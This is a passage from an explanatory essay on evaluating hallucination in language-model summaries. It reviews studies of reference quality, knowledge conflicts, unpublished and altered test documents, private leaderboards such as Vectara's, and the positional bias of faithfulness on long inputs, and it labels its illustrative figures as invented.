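Win rates also depend on how good the references are. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article to its reference summary. To find out why, they reviewed 143 of these comparisons and looked closely at 20 in which the reference had lost by at least three points. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. This is probably because the references are highlights that news sites write for people who have already seen the headline.

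Suppose a model's summaries are equally good on Reddit and news, at 5 out of 7. Its win rate against the reference summaries will be higher in the domain with weaker references, which will look like a generalisation gap. Comparing models before and after preference training reduces this problem because both are judged against the same references, but a given improvement in quality can still raise the win rate much more against mediocre references than against excellent ones.

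The judge can also miss failures that matter only in the new domain. In another experiment, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from an engineering forum and tested them on a cooking forum. Win rates were almost the same on both forums, partly because the judge accepted engineering-style answers to cooking questions. When they instructed the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rates of models trained only on engineering answers fell by 3 to 4 points.

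### Counting hallucinations in the same test

Only the measurement has to change. An evaluator could compare the Llama model trained with SFT on Reddit posts to the version then trained with DPO. Both would summarise the same 500 unseen Reddit posts and 500 news articles, with the same prompt and decoding settings. The judge would see each summary with its document, but no reference summary, and mark every hallucination.

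The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Model | Hallucination rate on Reddit | Hallucination rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24% | 15% |
| SFT, then DPO | 16% | 17% |

The generalisation gap in this example is one point, but DPO raised the hallucination rate on news by 2 points while cutting it by 8 on Reddit. The real model's win rate on news rose by 22 points, which doesn't rule out a similar result.

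The evaluator should also report the hallucination rate per claim. Preference training can lengthen summaries, as it did for OpenAI's models, and length alone can raise the rate per summary.

If human preferences for news summaries are available, training a version of the model on them would show how much of the 17% comes from training on the wrong kind of document.

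## Testing on new, unpublished and altered documents

A news article can be an unfamiliar kind of document for a model trained on Reddit posts and still describe events that were well covered in the model's pre-training data. The articles in CNN/DailyMail date from 2007 to 2015, so the pre-training data of any current model probably covers many of the same events. This can make the model's summaries look faithful even if they draw little from the article.

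### When memory and source agree

Suppose a 2015 article mentions Vice President Joe Biden and the summary gives him the same title. The model could have taken the title from the article or from its parametric knowledge, and the summary is faithful either way. If the model then summarises a 2021 article that gives his title as President, but still writes "Vice President", the title came from its parametric knowledge. Researchers call this kind of contradiction between a document and a model's parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict.

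In a question-answering experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), 26 of the 100 questions concerned facts with no earlier conflicting version, and the other 74 concerned facts that a synthetic update had changed. A model given the questions without any source text answered 19 of the 26 correctly and none of the 74. Someone who tested it only on the 26 might have wrongly concluded that it was reading its sources fairly well.

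A summariser's hallucination rate can also rise on new documents. For example, a summariser might take officials' titles from memory in 30% of its summaries. This would add nothing to the rate on articles where every title matches its memory, but if half of next year's articles concern officials who have changed jobs, about 15% of the summaries would contain a wrong title. Preference training on the familiar articles is unlikely to fix this, because both summaries in a pair will usually have the title right, leaving no title error for the model to learn from.

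An evaluator can avoid test documents that match what the model learned in training by using articles about facts that have since changed, unpublished documents, or documents edited to contradict what it learned.

### News about facts that have changed

In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called TempoSum from BBC and CNN articles. The summarisers they tested predate current preference-trained systems, so the rates are out of date. The experiment is still useful because they checked whether methods for improving faithfulness kept working on later news.

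#### Choosing the articles

The researchers began with Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Joe Biden, position held, Vice President of the United States". They assumed that the models had no information from after 2019 and looked for facts whose object had changed since then. Biden became President in 2021, so they listed both versions of the fact. They used only facts about positions held, because politicians are often in the news and often change jobs.

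An article qualified if it contained both the subject and the object of at least one listed fact and its reference summary contained at least one of the two. Cheang and colleagues dropped any article that overlapped with the XSum or CNN/DailyMail training data and sorted the rest by date.

| Source | Older test set | Later test set |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 6,254 articles, 2010–2017 | 2,260 articles, 2020–2022 |
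| CNN | 970 articles, 2012–2015 | 3,250 articles, 2020–2022 |

This rule finds articles that are likely, but not certain, to conflict with the model's memory. A 2020 article about Biden's years as vice president would qualify even though it agrees with that memory. The later articles also differ from the older ones in other ways; for example, many are about the pandemic. A stricter design would add articles from the same months about officials who had kept their jobs. If hallucination rose only where the facts had changed, stale memory would be the likely cause.

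#### Labelling the summaries

Four of the researchers labelled summaries of 150 random articles from each test set, with two people reading each one. They sorted hallucinations into three types:

- **Outdated** hallucinations agree with the world as it was before the article appeared.
- **Factual** hallucinations are true at the time of the article but missing from it, such as "US President" where the article has only "President".
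- **Non-verifiable** hallucinations have no support at any date. This type also includes completely ungrammatical sentences.

The two readers agreed on 68% to 85% of the labels, depending on the test set. The published percentages work out to whole numbers of summaries only if the disputed ones are excluded, which leaves 103 to 127 of the 150 summaries per model in each set. The disputed summaries are probably the harder cases, so the rates for all 150 could be different.

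#### Where the outdated facts came from

One of the models was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on either CNN/DailyMail or XSum. Given a 2021 CNN article about President Biden's orders on vaccine distribution, it attributed the orders to "Vice President Joe Biden". Its summary of a 2020 BBC article about Boris Johnson's lockdown referred to "Prime Minister David Cameron", who had left office four years earlier. XSum's articles date from 2010 to 2017, and Cameron was prime minister for most of that time. Choubey and colleagues saw XSum-trained models make a similar mistake with the Russia investigation.

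Cheang and colleagues also trained a Transformer with no pre-training, which could have learned its facts only from the summarisation data. On the later BBC articles, 33.33% of its summaries contained an outdated hallucination, against 39.81% for PEGASUS. Pre-training may have made the problem somewhat worse, then, but fine-tuning on XSum was enough to cause it. (Pre-training did help in another respect, cutting non-verifiable hallucinations from 67.59% to 24.07%.)

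A recent pre-training cutoff therefore does not guarantee up-to-date summaries. A developer who trains a model pre-trained in 2026 on preference pairs from XSum exposes it again to the politics of 2010 to 2017.

#### CLIFF and ENT

Cheang and colleagues then applied to PEGASUS two methods for improving faithfulness, CLIFF and ENT. CLIFF uses contrastive training, which teaches a summariser to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. As in preference training, the model learns from better and worse examples, but CLIFF is neither RLHF nor DPO. ENT adds a mechanism that copies important names from the article.

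| Model | Older CNN articles | Later CNN articles | Later BBC articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 7.89% | 10.24% | 61.11% |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 6.14% | 18.11% | 41.67% |
| PEGASUS with ENT | – | 40.94% | 61.11% |

CLIFF slightly lowered the hallucination rate on older CNN articles but raised it by almost 8 points on later ones. On BBC articles from those same later years, it lowered the rate by more than 19 points. A developer who tested CLIFF only on older CNN articles, or only on later BBC articles, would have missed the increase on later CNN articles. A faithfulness method therefore needs testing on later documents from each source where people will use it.

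The improvement on older CNN articles is also tiny, from 9 summaries to 7 out of 114. Dividing the change on later articles by this improvement gives a retained reduction of about −450%, which is too unstable to mean much. There is stronger evidence for the rise on later articles, from 13 summaries to 23 out of 127.

Cheang and colleagues attribute CLIFF's failure on CNN partly to continued reliance on parametric knowledge, but the labels suggest that this reliance explains only a small part of the failure. On later CNN articles, CLIFF produced 10 more summaries with hallucinations than plain PEGASUS did, but only 3 more with outdated hallucinations. ENT produced 39 more with hallucinations and no more with outdated ones. Something else about the later articles must have made both methods do worse. On BBC articles, CLIFF does seem to have corrected outdated facts. The number of summaries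 with hallucinations fell by 21 and the number with outdated ones by 16.

The researchers suspect that the problem with ENT is its copying mechanism, which recognises names such as "Boris Johnson" but not descriptions such as "the prime minister". That could explain why ENT didn't help on the BBC articles, but it less convincingly explains a rate four times as high as PEGASUS's on CNN.

#### Repeating the test with current models

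There appears to be no published repetition of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, and the closest results measure something else. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), every model was less accurate at telling real news from falsified news when the events came after its knowledge cutoff, with an average drop of 5% for the Llama models. In *NTS-CoT* (2026), volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of summaries of single news articles, from a sample of 1,500, but a single overall figure can't show whether summaries of later news are worse.

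Larger models may add fewer facts from memory than PEGASUS did. Among the hallucinated summary statements that *HALoGEN* (2025) checked by hand, 17 were extrinsic, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. This is thin evidence, and extrinsic hallucinations include inventions as well as facts recalled from memory.

TempoSum can no longer show whether a model's low hallucination rate holds on unfamiliar documents. A model trained in 2025 was trained on many articles in which Biden is President, so what it learned now matches the articles that were supposed to contradict it. A new version needs facts that changed after the latest date in any of the model's training data, including its preference pairs.

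The date limit also guards against the model having seen earlier reports of the same event in training. For this reason, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which tested question answering, added a set of questions drawn only from pages published after the last training data.

The changed facts can also come from outside politics. A law firm could use judgments that apply an amended statute, and a hospital could use notes written after a change in dosing guidance. A large reorganisation is particularly useful because it changes many facts at once. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test what models know, with passages that were each true at their date.

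### Unpublished stories and new books

A model cannot have seen an unpublished document, or news coverage of it, in training. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 25 short stories that nine writers had never put online. Eight of the writers had a writing degree, and seven had published other work. Each judged summaries of their own stories, so the judges were the people who knew the stories best, and the researchers did not have to pay strangers to read them.

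GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, though Claude refused to summarise two. The writers used four possible ratings to judge whether each summary misrepresented the story or made things up. GPT-4's summaries got the best rating 44% of the time, Claude's 30% and Llama's 8%.

Subtracting those figures from 100 would not give hallucination rates, because the second-best rating meant "mostly accurate but some details aren't clear", which could describe a vague summary with nothing false in it. Summaries with the top rating could also contain errors. Most of the writers marked individual errors after giving their ratings, and summaries with the top rating for faithfulness had an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors, about the same as those rated one level lower (0.87). The writers may have missed some errors when they gave their ratings because they had not yet started looking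 for particular ones. An evaluator who wants a hallucination rate should ask raters to mark errors, then count the summaries that have any.

The models rank in the same order by number of marked errors, with 16 for GPT-4, 26 for Claude and 62 for Llama. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama because its context window was too short for most of the stories. It summarised those in pieces and then combined the results, sometimes merging two characters or splitting one in two.

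To check that the stories were unfamiliar, Subbiah and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text and reaches 1 for perfect prediction. A smaller version of Llama 2 scored between 9.2 and 21.6 on the stories and 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*. This rules out memorisation on the scale of a famous novel, but a story the model had seen once might also have a high perplexity, so the writers' statement that they had never put the stories online is better evidence.

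A model's expectations can still cause errors on a text it has never seen. Some errors in the study came from assuming a conventional relationship where the story described something else. Most errors involved what characters did or felt, and all three models had lower average ratings on stories with unreliable narrators. The study had no matching set of published stories, so it can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the difficulty of fiction.

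#### Books that people had just read

Few people will read a whole novel to check a summary of it, so Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books came out in 2023 or 2024 and averaged about 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised them, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers checked each claim against the book.

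| Model | Unfaithful claims | Partly supported claims | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.10% | 6.65% | 8.75% |
| GPT-4 | 4.55% | 15.98% | 20.53% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.64% | 12.08% | 19.72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.26% | 13.08% | 24.34% |
| Mixtral | 11.47% | 17.20% | 28.67% |

A strict count would include partly supported claims, because each contains something the book doesn't support. Including them quadruples Claude's rate and puts GPT-4 Turbo slightly ahead of GPT-4.

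These rates are per claim, so the share of summaries containing an error can be much higher. Claude's summaries had about 23 claims each. If errors were spread independently, a 2.10% rate would put at least one unfaithful claim in nearly 40% of summaries, and an 8.75% rate would do so in about 88%. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would make the true figures lower.

Outside knowledge seems to have caused very few of the unfaithful claims. Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of them and found that only 5.7% required information from outside the book to refute, while half required indirect reasoning about the story. A test of whether a model follows a changed job title would miss most errors of this kind.

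New books are also more likely than unpublished stories to be in a model's training data. A model released in early 2024 could have trained on a novel from early 2023, or on reviews of it. Subbiah and colleagues warn of this risk for recent books in general.

Neither study tested these chat models as they were before preference training, so the results can't show what that training contributed. To find out, the same people would have to spend more time reading.

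### Altered documents

An evaluator can change the facts in a document instead of waiting for them to change in the world. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), a question-answering benchmark, shows how hard such altered documents can be for a model. The researchers started with multiple-choice school science questions. For each one, a language model wrote a long passage with made-up evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The researchers kept a passage if it contained all the words of that answer, a check that had agreed almost perfectly with people's judgement in a pilot study. They ended up with about 1,000 questions.

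The prompt told models to use only the information provided. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage. When given the false passages, it gave the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People did so 95% of the time on a subset.

How well known a fact is seems to strongly affect whether models follow an altered passage, so we can't conclude that GPT-4o ignores half of what it reads. In another part of FaithEval, Ming and colleagues altered passages about less universal facts, such as the tiger's name in the novel *Life of Pi*. Most models did at least as well when given only the altered passage as when given only the original, and Command R did better (88% against 81%). Models struggled when they received both passages and had to notice the conflict.

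#### Changing names in news articles

Summarisation models have also restored names that were edited out of their source documents. To study gender bias, Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, replaced first names, pronouns and titles in 683 news articles, making 20 versions of each, and had versions of BART, PEGASUS and Llama 2 summarise them. All three kinds of model sometimes restored the original name. The largest Llama 2 model wrote "Mikhail Gorbachev" 27 times when that name did not match anyone in the edited article, and the middle-sized one did so 53 times. This is rare across 13,660 edited versions, although most of the articles would have had nothing to do with Gorbachev.

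Steen and Markert usually kept the surnames, which must have made the originals easier to recognise. They also admit that some edited articles contradict history.

Changing a name can also cause hallucinations. *AdvSumm* (2025) reports that after name changes, BART sometimes hallucinated a person's nationality, and for Asian nationalities it did so significantly more often than a version trained to avoid this. Such a hallucination comes from an association with the new name, not from memory of the original article.

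#### A worked example

Suppose an old news article reported that the Louvre would close the gallery holding the *Mona Lisa* for six weeks. An evaluator could make three edited copies and compare the summaries.

| Edit | Phrase in the summary | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Leonardo's *Mona Lisa*" | Memory or the article, with no way to tell |
| "Leonardo da Vinci" becomes "Raphael" | "Leonardo's *Mona Lisa*" | Memory, possibly used to correct an apparent mistake |
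| Painter's name deleted | "Leonardo's *Mona Lisa*" | Memory, used to fill in a missing detail |
| "Six weeks" becomes "nine weeks" | "closed for six weeks" | Memory of this article or another report of the closure |

A drawback of the Raphael edit is that anyone summarising the article might take it for the journalist's slip and correct it. The result is still a hallucination, but it may be what many readers would want. Nobody would think "nine weeks" was a slip, so a model's change back to "six weeks" can't be defended as a correction.

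*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which edits source documents to detect omissions in summaries, offers sensible rules for altering documents. An edit must change the claim, not just reword it, keep the same type of information and grammatical form, and leave the text plausible. In its example, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools becomes "nearly two thirds". The evaluator also has to change every mention of the fact, because an article that gives six weeks in one paragraph and nine in another tests whether the model can handle a contradiction.

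Summaries that leave the fact out need a separate count, as in Choubey and colleagues' edits of XSum articles. Suppose an evaluator alters 200 articles and gets these invented results:

| | Summaries that give the fact | Summaries with the old version | Share of all summaries | Share of summaries that give the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 120 | 36 | 18% | 30% |
| After | 60 | 12 | 6% | 20% |

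The share of all summaries that gave the old version of the fact fell by two thirds. Much of that drop occurred because fewer summaries mentioned the fact at all, since the error rate among those that did mention it fell by only a third.

#### Ignoring the document or correcting it

*ClashEval* (2024) gives some idea of how often models might be correcting what looks like a mistake. It put altered answers into web documents and separated cases where only the document was right from those where only the model's own earlier answer was right.

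| Model | Followed the document when only the document was right | Followed the document when only the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |

These models mostly followed the document when it was right and resisted much more when it was wrong, so they weren't simply ignoring documents. Some of that difference may come from models being surer of answers they know well. ClashEval counts following a false document as an error, while a faithfulness test would count it as a success, so Claude looks much better than GPT-4o on ClashEval and would look much worse on a faithfulness test.

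Some developers want a model to use its own knowledge when the supplied facts are wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system designed to do this. With one of its models, Qwen, accuracy on such questions rose by 76 to 96 points. The paper warns that its evidence does not support correcting the supplied text from the model's memory when the text is newer and more authoritative, as it usually is when someone asks for a summary of a recent document.

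Instructions can reduce the ambiguity, but they may change how the model treats ordinary documents. When Ming and colleagues told models to report any conflicts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on normal passages fell from 90% to 85%. The test should therefore use the prompt the summariser will have in practice.

Deleting a fact avoids the problem because it leaves no mistake to correct. Ming and colleagues tried this with questions as well, removing the evidence and telling models to answer "unknown". Every model scored between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original passages. For summaries, the evaluator would count how often the deleted fact reappeared in them.

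A model that answers questions about altered documents faithfully can still write unfaithful summaries, as Si and colleagues found with Context-DPO. Testing with such questions is even less informative for a method such as CANOE, because its training included passages with false facts.

### Cost, realism and what a failure proves

| | Articles about changed facts | Unpublished documents | Altered documents |
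|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Moderate, since a database can help find the articles but people must label the summaries | High if people must read long texts; *FABLES* cost about $40 per summary | Low, since a program can search summaries for the old and new versions |
| Realism | Real documents, but chosen because a fact changed | High if they come from the intended user | Low when an edit contradicts common knowledge, better when it is plausible |
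| Expiry | When a new model trains on later data | When somebody publishes them or a developer trains on them | Evaluators can make new edits, but models may train on published ones |
| What a failure proves | An outdated fact points to stale memory | The model hallucinated without having seen the text, for reasons that need further work | A restored fact points to memory, though the model may have been correcting an apparent error |

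How much work it takes to test on unpublished documents depends mainly on who reads them. The writers in Subbiah and colleagues' study and the readers in Kim and colleagues' study already knew the texts, and an organisation has people like that on its staff. An engineer can check a summary of her own report much faster than a stranger could. Keeping the documents private takes some care, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer. Subbiah and colleagues used the available forms and settings to ask the companies not to train on the stories or store them for long.

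A hospital that wants to know how often a summariser hallucinates on its notes should start by testing it on unpublished ones, since neither of the other tests gives a rate for ordinary documents. If the rate is high, edited copies of the same notes can help find the cause. The evaluator might change a drug's usual dose to an unusual but possible one and check whether the summary gives the usual dose instead. The objection that the model is only correcting a mistake is much weaker here, because some patients really are on unusual doses, and a summary that replaces one with the standard dose could harm them.

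## Private benchmarks with longer and more technical documents

Few organisations can spare staff to check hundreds of summaries of their own documents, so many rely on a benchmark that somebody else runs. In a private benchmark, the organiser keeps the test documents secret, runs each model on them and publishes only the scores. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a widely used example called the Hallucination Leaderboard. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the leaderboard's small set of short public documents with a much larger private set, and the hallucination rates of several leading models rose sharply.

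### What secrecy protects against

If the test articles are secret, a developer can't deliberately train on them, or look up the ones its model got wrong and fix those cases individually. Vectara withholds its articles to prevent this kind of overfitting, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a page about the project by the software agency DEV.co.

The text of the articles may still be public. Vectara published two samples from the new set, one from a news article about panic attacks and one from a technical manual for an electronic device. Web crawls collect both kinds of text, so both samples may well have been in a model's pre-training data, even though its developer didn't know the test would use them. If the rest of the set is similar, it is much less private than the unpublished short stories that Subbiah and colleagues used.

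Developers can also tune a model to a test they have never seen, by submitting many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions that all have a true hallucination rate of 5%. By chance alone, the best version would score about 3.7% on a test of 1,000 articles and about 4.5% on a test of 7,700, so developers gain less from this method when the test set is larger.

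Training against the judge is a more serious problem, and a larger set does not prevent it. Vectara's judge is a detector called HHEM, which scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Vectara has also released an open version, HHEM-2.1-Open. A developer could use it to label preference pairs on any documents, and a model trained on those pairs would probably score better on the private articles. Some of the improvement would be genuine, but some might come from learning which errors the detector misses.

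Testing a commercial model also exposes the articles to its developer. Vectara has published the exact prompt that comes before each article, so a developer could search its logs for that prompt to collect the articles.

Readers lose something too, because nobody outside Vectara can search the articles for overlap with training data or check the detector's verdicts on them.

#### A half-public alternative

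Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, launched in December 2024, has 860 public and 859 private examples. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to summarise the document or answer a question about it. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. At launch, three language models from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged every response. They first disqualified any response that did not properly address the request, so a model couldn't do well by writing almost nothing. They then checked whether the document supported everything in the response. A second version followed in December 2025 as part of the FACTS Benchmark Suite, a wider collection of tests.

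Publishing half the examples lets readers compare a model's scores on the public and private halves. A score of 85% on the public half and 75% on the private half would raise the suspicion that the developer had trained the model on the public examples. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might have been trained on the source documents behind both halves, and tuning it to please the judges would raise both scores. The headline score averages the two halves, so a reader who saw only the 80% average would miss the gap between 85% and 75%.

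### Vectara's change of documents

According to Vectara's August 2025 documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* page, the old test used 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/Daily Mail. Vectara calculated hallucination rates from the 831 documents that no model refused to summarise. The documents were available in a public dataset alongside the models' summaries, and CNN/Daily Mail is one of the most common training sets for summarisers. The old leaderboard therefore measured hallucination rates on documents that were about as familiar to the models as possible.

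By August 2025 the old test no longer separated the best models. The top 25 had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%, a difference of about 11 summaries out of 831. GPT-3.5 Turbo, then more than two years old, hallucinated in 1.9% of its summaries and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting in 1.4%, a difference of about four summaries.

Vectara changed several things at once.

| | Old leaderboard, August 2025 | New leaderboard |
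|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000, of which 831 counted | 7,731 |
| Length | Short | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Subjects | Mostly CNN/Daily Mail news | Technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business |
| Complexity | Not labelled | 3,792 low and 3,939 high |
| Access | Public | Private |
| Prompt | Asks for a concise summary that sticks to the passage | Also forbids inference and limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length |
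| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co in May 2026 |

The next table compares the August 2025 rates with those Vectara announced when it launched the new leaderboard. Newer models have since replaced several of the models listed, but the table still shows how differently the switch to the new leaderboard affected each model's rate.

| Model | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
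| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch, less than half a point above its old rate. gpt-oss-120b had a slightly lower rate than Flash-Lite on the old scores, but its rate at least quadrupled. Anyone choosing between the two by those old scores would have picked the model that did much worse on the new articles.

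### Why the rates rose

These results are consistent with models hallucinating more on unfamiliar documents, but they don't prove it. The new articles are also longer and more technical, and a model can do poorly on a long processor manual even if it was trained on many of them.

The new prompt could have moved the rates in either direction. Telling a model not to infer or use its own knowledge should reduce hallucination. But the prompt also allows summaries up to 20% as long as the document, which is 2,000 words for a 10,000-word report, while most models on the old leaderboard averaged between 60 and 120 words. Longer summaries could raise the rate simply because they contain more claims. If gpt-oss-120b had gone from 10 claims per summary to 45, its rate would have risen from 2.4% to about 10% even if each claim were just as reliable. Vectara records each model's average summary length,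 so readers can check how much of a rise length might explain.

The detector may have contributed as well. In *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, Intel reported that its Neural Chat 7B model had topped the leaderboard with a rate of 2.8%, ahead of GPT-4 at 3%. By August 2025 the order had reversed, with GPT-4 at 1.8% and a version of Neural Chat at 2.6%. Vectara had by then replaced its first detector, HHEM-1.0, with HHEM-2.1. The models may also have changed, so this doesn't prove that the detector caused the reversal, but differences this small could easily depend on which detector is used.

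A different judge and mix of tasks can produce a much larger increase in the measured rate. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from a leaderboard that covers both summarising articles and answering questions from them. Its judge is a language model that is shown human-labelled examples of hallucinations. GPT-4o's rate there is 15.85%, compared with 1.5% on Vectara's old leaderboard, and o3-mini's at its high setting is 12.52%, compared with 0.8%. DeepSeek's R1-0528 rose only from 7.7% to 9.78%, so its rate was about five times GPT-4o's on the old leaderboard but is lower than GPT-4o's on this one. A rise from 2% to 10% on a new benchmark therefore can't be attributed to the documents unless the task and the judge stayed the same.

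None of these explanations easily accounts for Flash-Lite, because a stricter detector or harder articles would normally raise every model's rate at least somewhat. Perhaps Flash-Lite writes short summaries that stay close to the text. Vectara notes that several of the models above 10% are "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, and such models may add their own conclusions. The old scores give mixed support to that idea. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a rate of 14.3% against 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, but GPT-5 had a lower rate with high reasoning than with minimal.

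Outsiders could measure the effect of the new prompt by running it on the old public documents, judging the summaries with HHEM-2.1-Open, and comparing the results with the old prompt's. Only Vectara can run the other test needed, which uses the old prompt and the old detector on the new articles.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. Its announcement ends by recommending the company's detector and correction tool, and its model Mockingbird-2-Echo came fifth on the old leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. High rates in other companies' models help sell these products. This is a reason to want an independent test on similar documents, though it doesn't make the rates wrong.

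Whatever caused the rise, neither leaderboard isolates the effect of preference training. Intel used DPO to train Neural Chat from a model based on Mistral-7B, but the leaderboard has no entry for the same model just before DPO, so readers can't tell how much DPO contributed to its low 2.8% hallucination rate. The closest entry is Mistral's own 7B Instruct v0.3, at 9.5%, which is a different model with its own later training. For most commercial models, outsiders also don't know what kinds of document the preference pairs came from, so they can't say which of Vectara's ten fields were absent from the model's preference training.

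### Comparisons within the new set

Comparing articles within the new set avoids many of these problems, because every article gets the same prompt and the same detector. Vectara found that models hallucinated consistently more on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. When it sorted the articles into ten groups by length, the hallucination rate generally rose with length. It also found consistent differences between fields, although individual models varied.

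These benchmarks are better evidence that the kind of document matters than the change of leaderboard is. They don't show which property of the document matters, because the properties tend to occur together. For instance, a technical manual is likely to be longer than a news story. The following invented figures show how an effect of length could look like an effect of complexity.

| | Short articles | Long articles | Overall rate |
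|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 800 articles, 6% | 200 articles, 16% | 8% |
| High complexity | 200 articles, 6% | 800 articles, 16% | 14% |

The overall hallucination rate here is 6 percentage points higher for complex articles, even though complexity makes no difference among articles of the same length. Publishing the rate for each combination of length and complexity would show whether length explains such a gap, and Vectara's more than 7,700 articles are enough to do this.

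Complexity also differs from unfamiliarity. Public processor manuals are complex but may be very common in a model's pre-training data, while an informal email between two colleagues at a pump factory is simple and completely new. If the detector makes more mistakes on technical text, those mistakes will cause some of the difference in measured hallucination rate between simple and complex articles.

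### How length affects faithfulness

A longer document can make a summary less faithful even if the summary doesn't get longer. The model has to find the relevant passages among more irrelevant ones, and language models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long input. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also summarise the middle less faithfully.

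They used six datasets, with inputs averaging from about 800 words to 88,000. Some inputs were groups of separate documents, and others were scientific papers divided into sections. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models summarised most of them. MiniCheck then scored each sentence of each summary.

To measure faithfulness by position, Wan and colleagues matched each summary sentence with the document that supported it best and used only that score. Comparing the whole summary with each document would make a faithful summary look unfaithful. For example, if each of a summary's five sentences accurately describes a different one of five documents, comparing the summary with any one document using MiniCheck would give a score of 20%, because that document supports only one sentence. That score measures how much of the summary is about the document, rather than how faithful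 the summary is.

On four of the six datasets, the scores mostly formed a U shape, with summaries more faithful to the first and last parts of the input than to the middle. The Mixtral models' scores were skewed more towards the beginning. For the longest inputs, of 100 documents each, Wan and colleagues used existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Claude scored worse on the middle, while Gemini scored better there than at either end. Gemini's average was lower than the other two models'.

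#### Moving the important document

Documents in the middle might be harder to summarise, so the researchers also changed the order. They ranked the documents in each input by similarity to the reference summary, then put the most similar ones first, in the middle or last. The table gives GPT-4o's average faithfulness score for each order, and higher is better.

| Input | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
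|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Groups of news articles (MultiNews) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Groups of scientific texts (MultiXScience) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents (SummHay) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones come first. Their results support this on only two of the five datasets, MultiNews and MultiXScience. On both sets of papers, the middle was the best place, though the differences were small. On the 100-document sets, putting the important documents last scored 21.9 points higher than putting them first.

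The order clearly matters, but models don't always neglect the middle. For very long inputs, GPT-4o seems to have concentrated on whatever came last. Evaluators need to test where a model is weakest rather than assume it is halfway through a document. This applies even more to current models, since the models discussed here all date from 2024 or earlier.

#### Adding documents one at a time

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues had the models summarise one document, then the same document with a second added, and so on. On scientific and medical papers, faithfulness fell at first as the input grew, then recovered beyond a certain length. On groups of news articles, it rose steadily for most models. The researchers suggest that at some length a model shifts its focus to the later documents.

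The scoring method may explain part of the recovery. Each sentence gets the score of whichever document supports it best, so adding documents can raise a given summary's score but never lower it. Almost any large set of news articles will contain some support for a vague sentence such as "Officials expressed concern".

These results seem to conflict with Vectara's, where hallucination generally rose with length, but both can be right because the two studies count differently. Wan and colleagues averaged over sentences, while Vectara counts a summary as a failure if its overall score falls below the threshold. Vectara's rate can therefore rise as summaries get longer, even if each sentence is as reliable as before. Vectara's trend is more useful for choosing a current model because it covers newer models, but the sentence average is better for finding out whether length makes the model itself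 less reliable.

#### Splitting up long documents

Many summarisation systems avoid long inputs by splitting the document. Wan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in two ways. One summarised each part separately and merged the summaries, and the other went through the parts in order, updating a running summary. They also had the model summarise the parts in every possible order and combine the results. All three methods produced less faithful summaries than giving GPT-4o the whole input. The running summary tended to draw mainly on the first or last document and include little from those in between.

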